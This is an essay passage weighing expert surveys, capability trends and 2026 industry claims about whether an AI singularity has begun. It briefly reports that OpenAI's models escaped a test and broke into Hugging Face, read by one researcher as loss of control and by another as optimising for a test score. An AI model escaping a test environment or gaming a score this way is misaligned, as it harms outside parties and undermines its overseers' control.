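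### From AGI to a singularity

The panel's answer comes in two parts, and newspapers tend to print only the year. An 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and an even chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all, give

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

or about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts also put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, again assuming that AGI arrives. Those become 20% and 60%. An even chance overall falls at about 2057, seven years later than the headline.

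This calculation is only approximate, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. Suppose the panel had three members:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Second member | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Third member | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the middle member's real forecast is 27%. The example exaggerates the problem, because people who are confident that AGI will come usually also expect it early, and then the two methods give nearly the same answer.

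There is also a difference between AGI existing and most panelists agreeing that it exists. Experts could argue for years about whether a system qualifies, and the forecast includes that delay. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another of the panel's questions, which asked people to predict what panelists would say. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance, and thinks that everyone would notice it, should expect either nearly all panelists or hardly any to report it, so "30% of panelists" would describe neither outcome well. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for a probability.

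All of these figures are about AGI, and a singularity requires a further step. To ask about that step, AI Impacts presented researchers with the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. It then asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In 2016, 29% thought it likely, 21% gave it about an even chance and 50% thought it unlikely. The share who gave it at least an even chance hardly changed over the next seven years, despite rapid progress in AI. It was 54% in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and a little over half in 2023.

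If "likely" means roughly 80%, "even" 50% and "unlikely" 20%, the answers from 2016 average 44%. Multiplying the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 by that average gives about an 18% chance of AGI by 2050 followed by a tenfold acceleration within five years, less than half the chance of AGI alone. The 18% is an illustration, not anyone's forecast, because the two numbers come from different people, ten years apart, who were thinking of different machines.

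Researchers are more willing to expect a slower version. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of matching typical humans in most of them, and a 75% chance that it would do so within thirty years. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave an 80% chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress within thirty years of human-level AI. So the main disagreement is over speed, which matters for a forecast within a lifetime. A 30-year-old who can expect to live until 2076 would see the end of a thirty-year transition only if AGI arrived by about 2046.

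Specialists in automated AI research don't agree either. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with leading researchers in the field, who were divided on the timing of recursive improvement and on whether an explosion was possible. But the idea has become respectable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and senior staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

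The panel also forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. This question comes closer to a singularity than the one about AGI. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, like agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts gave level 10 an average chance of 11%, and the superforecasters 8.5%. Both groups thought level 8 was the most likely.

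### The trends that forecasters extend

Forecasters who expect early dates mostly extend one of two trends. The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time. Shivam puts this at about four minutes for the best Claude model of March 2024 and about twelve hours for the best models of early 2026. That is about a 180-fold increase in two years, or a doubling about every three months.

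A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings above twelve hours. If the trend continues, AI would reach it around the end of 2027 at one doubling every three months, in mid-2028 at one every four months, and in mid-2030 at one every seven months, the rate METR measured for the years since 2019.

METR can no longer check the trend line, though, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That figure is for a success rate of 50%, which is too low for many jobs. At 80%, the same model's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. The tasks are also mostly self-contained software work that a computer can score.

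The panel's forecasts for the 80% horizon are oddly cautious. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the experts gave an even chance of reaching eight hours only by 2030, which implies that doublings would soon take at least four times as long. The superforecasters chose 2028. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on spending and electricity. If they were just being careful about a number that seemed large, their date for AGI may be too late for the same reason.

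The other trend is in Epoch AI's combined test score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score by a public model rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year. That is close to the 14 points a year Epoch AI had measured since September 2024.

The index also needs tests hard enough to separate the best models. Once those models answer nearly every question in a test correctly, the differences between their scores depend on whatever harder tests remain. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its own mathematics test exhausted. Scores also don't translate naturally into the work a model can do, so nobody can say which score would count as AGI.

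METR went beyond public information to investigate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval 1.3 to 3 times). RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR's researchers estimate that the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the rate would have risen to 1.2 times its old level without AI's help, and AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

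This is the best evidence so far that Good's loop has begun, and it is newer than Anthropic's September statement that it had seen no sustained doubling. But it depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, and that analysis would help most in judging whether the acceleration will continue. A single doubling also isn't a runaway, which would require the pace to keep rising.

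### How recent forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in its 2022 tournament superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The April forecast for the 80% time horizon was nearly out of date within weeks. METR published the Mythos figure on May 8, before the survey had closed, and it was already close to what the experts expected for December.

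Some well-informed people also underestimated how much research would speed up. Zvi says that METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Other forecasts overestimated progress. In late 2024 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In December 2025, no AI system could do everything the most capable people could. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at Davos in 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. His deadline is another year away.

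AI Futures Project reports that volunteers' combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

The underestimates mostly concern measurable results, such as exam scores or revenue, while Musk's missed forecast concerned general ability. Forecasters can make both errors about the same technology, because a system can beat every forecast on mathematics and still fail at ordinary parts of a job. A forecaster who makes the expected date of AGI earlier by as much as benchmark results beat expectations would therefore probably overcorrect. But ignoring a run of misses mostly in the same direction would be less reasonable.

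### Who said that the singularity had begun?

In May 2026, after Google's annual product event, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. His claim is the mildest, since it implies that the singularity is still ahead. Google sells AI agents, so he had a reason to make them sound like the start of something large.

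Musk was blunter, posting on July 22 that "We are in the Singularity". He did not define the term or argue for the claim. His rocket company SpaceX, which owns xAI, had sold shares to the public in June.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, followed three days later. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him on the podcast *Relentless*: "We're now, like, in the singularity". He called it the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way". His reported remarks include no measurement to support the claim. He was more careful in a 2025 essay, which described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI updating its own code by itself.

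On the podcast, Altman promised that the singularity would be "hugely positive" and criticised the "terrifying" visions of unnamed rivals. He had an interest in sounding optimistic, because OpenAI depends on investors who expect enormous growth and had disclosed a few days earlier that its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the only detailed case, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on October 17. He published the text as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*. Clark defines the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress until people find it hard to keep up, and says that convincing evidence of its beginning appeared in 2026. His evidence comes from several fields:

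- In mathematics, AI systems proposed solutions to long-standing problems, and in many cases supplied the central idea.
- In biology, researchers used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs designed largely by AI are in trials.
- In robotics, AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment without help.

Some of Clark's examples are solid, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that one of Anthropic's models helped to produce in July, which mathematicians have checked. But his claim is about the pace of science, which a list of discoveries doesn't measure. He says himself that research productivity has been falling for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. To show that AI has reversed this decline, he would need figures for whole fields rather than the examples he gives.

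He was also speaking nine days before Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that the company sought a valuation of $2 trillion. Clark acknowledges that he both narrates AI's progress and helps cause it. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had called an earlier Anthropic warning about self-improving AI partly positioning, but said the admission was no less real for that. The same seems true of Clark's lecture. His interest in the claim is a reason to check it, which is at least possible.

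### The replies

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own statement. Shivam reports that Russell pointed out that Altman had recently spoken of AI only by March 2028 doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, among the most pessimistic in the field about AI risk, also rejected the claim, saying that rapid progress is not itself the singularity.

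Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the older survey with Müller, compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because today's systems don't go on learning from their work. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he likens them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". If his comparison with the black hole is right, nobody, including Altman and Musk, can know whether we have already crossed that point.

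Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, doesn't expect a singularity this decade. He complained that none of the executives had defined the word, which is true of Altman and Musk, though Clark later gave a definition. He also argued that companies which boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people, and that people can still switch the systems off. The last point matters less, because an intelligence explosion could happen in a data centre whose owners could shut it down but chose not to.

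Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, dismissed the talk of a singularity as "made up". In March he had said that AGI had effectively been achieved. The two statements are consistent if AGI and a singularity are different things. Huang also has an interest in both claims, because customers who believe in AGI buy more of Nvidia's chips, while fear of runaway AI encourages governments to restrict those chips.

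One person reporters consulted did agree with Altman. James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, said the Hugging Face attack showed AI had "slipped from our control". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, answered that the models had only been optimising for a high score on the test OpenAI had set them. Either way, the attack is evidence about control and reveals little about whether AI is improving itself.

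### What Anthropic told investors

Companies choose their words more carefully in a share prospectus than on a podcast, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's prospectus went through three versions in about two weeks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the original filing of October 26 listed AI that helps to build its successors among the risks. An amendment of November 2 added that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, which is reached when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

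In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), says the company reached this decision "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Headlines that Anthropic had reached the threshold were therefore accurate but easy to misread. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the company and thought, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

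The threshold appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the company must take more precautions once it is met. A company might well declare such a threshold met early, to be safe. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports another reason for doing so from the November 2 version: data on the pace of progress arrive late, so Anthropic might recognise an acceleration only after it had happened.

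Anthropic's incentives in the filing are mixed. A long list of risks protects a company in court, so it has little reason to leave out a remote one. But self-improving AI is also what Anthropic is selling. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as the core of the business plan, since the company says it will lose to its rivals without self-improving AI.

On November 30 Amodei wrote that today's AI can't build its successor without people but may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, says Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

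### Do the claims fit any of the three meanings?

Clark quotes Vinge's definition of the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", but he still models the economy four years ahead. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he described an extreme scenario in which American output grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. The forecasting record is a better test. If we had passed the point Vinge described, predictions about AI should be failing badly. Those for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, and later ones have been wrong by months or a few years, mostly in a known direction. Vinge also thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence, and Anthropic's prospectus describes AI that exceeds top experts in nearly every mental field as still to come.

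**Accelerating change** is the meaning that fits best, at least within AI. METR's finding suggests that progress at one leading company doubled its pace in about a year, whereas Kurzweil expected technology as a whole to take ten years to do so. Release dates also seem to show acceleration. Shivam reports that the gap between Anthropic's main models shrank from 444 days to about 60, though companies decide what to call a new model, so the gaps partly reflect marketing.

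Outside AI the case is much weaker. Even Clark's extreme scenario means growth of about 9% a year, roughly what China managed for three decades. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but people could follow it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), by a Princeton computer scientist, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

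**The intelligence explosion.** ABC News took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. In a weak sense it can, because AI does much of the programming and some of the research behind its successors. Good's argument depends on machines designing better machines than people can, which Amodei's statement of November 30 rules out for now. It also depends on each improvement leading to more than one further improvement. A single doubling of the pace could occur whether self-improvement keeps accelerating or fades.

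Anthropic has meanwhile begun to slow the loop deliberately. It bars a newly trained frontier model from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Such a law would limit AI systems to about four to six generations a year, even if training and testing took no time. It would impose a minimum generation time, the kind of limit Ord expects to prevent a mathematical singularity, though progress could still be very fast.
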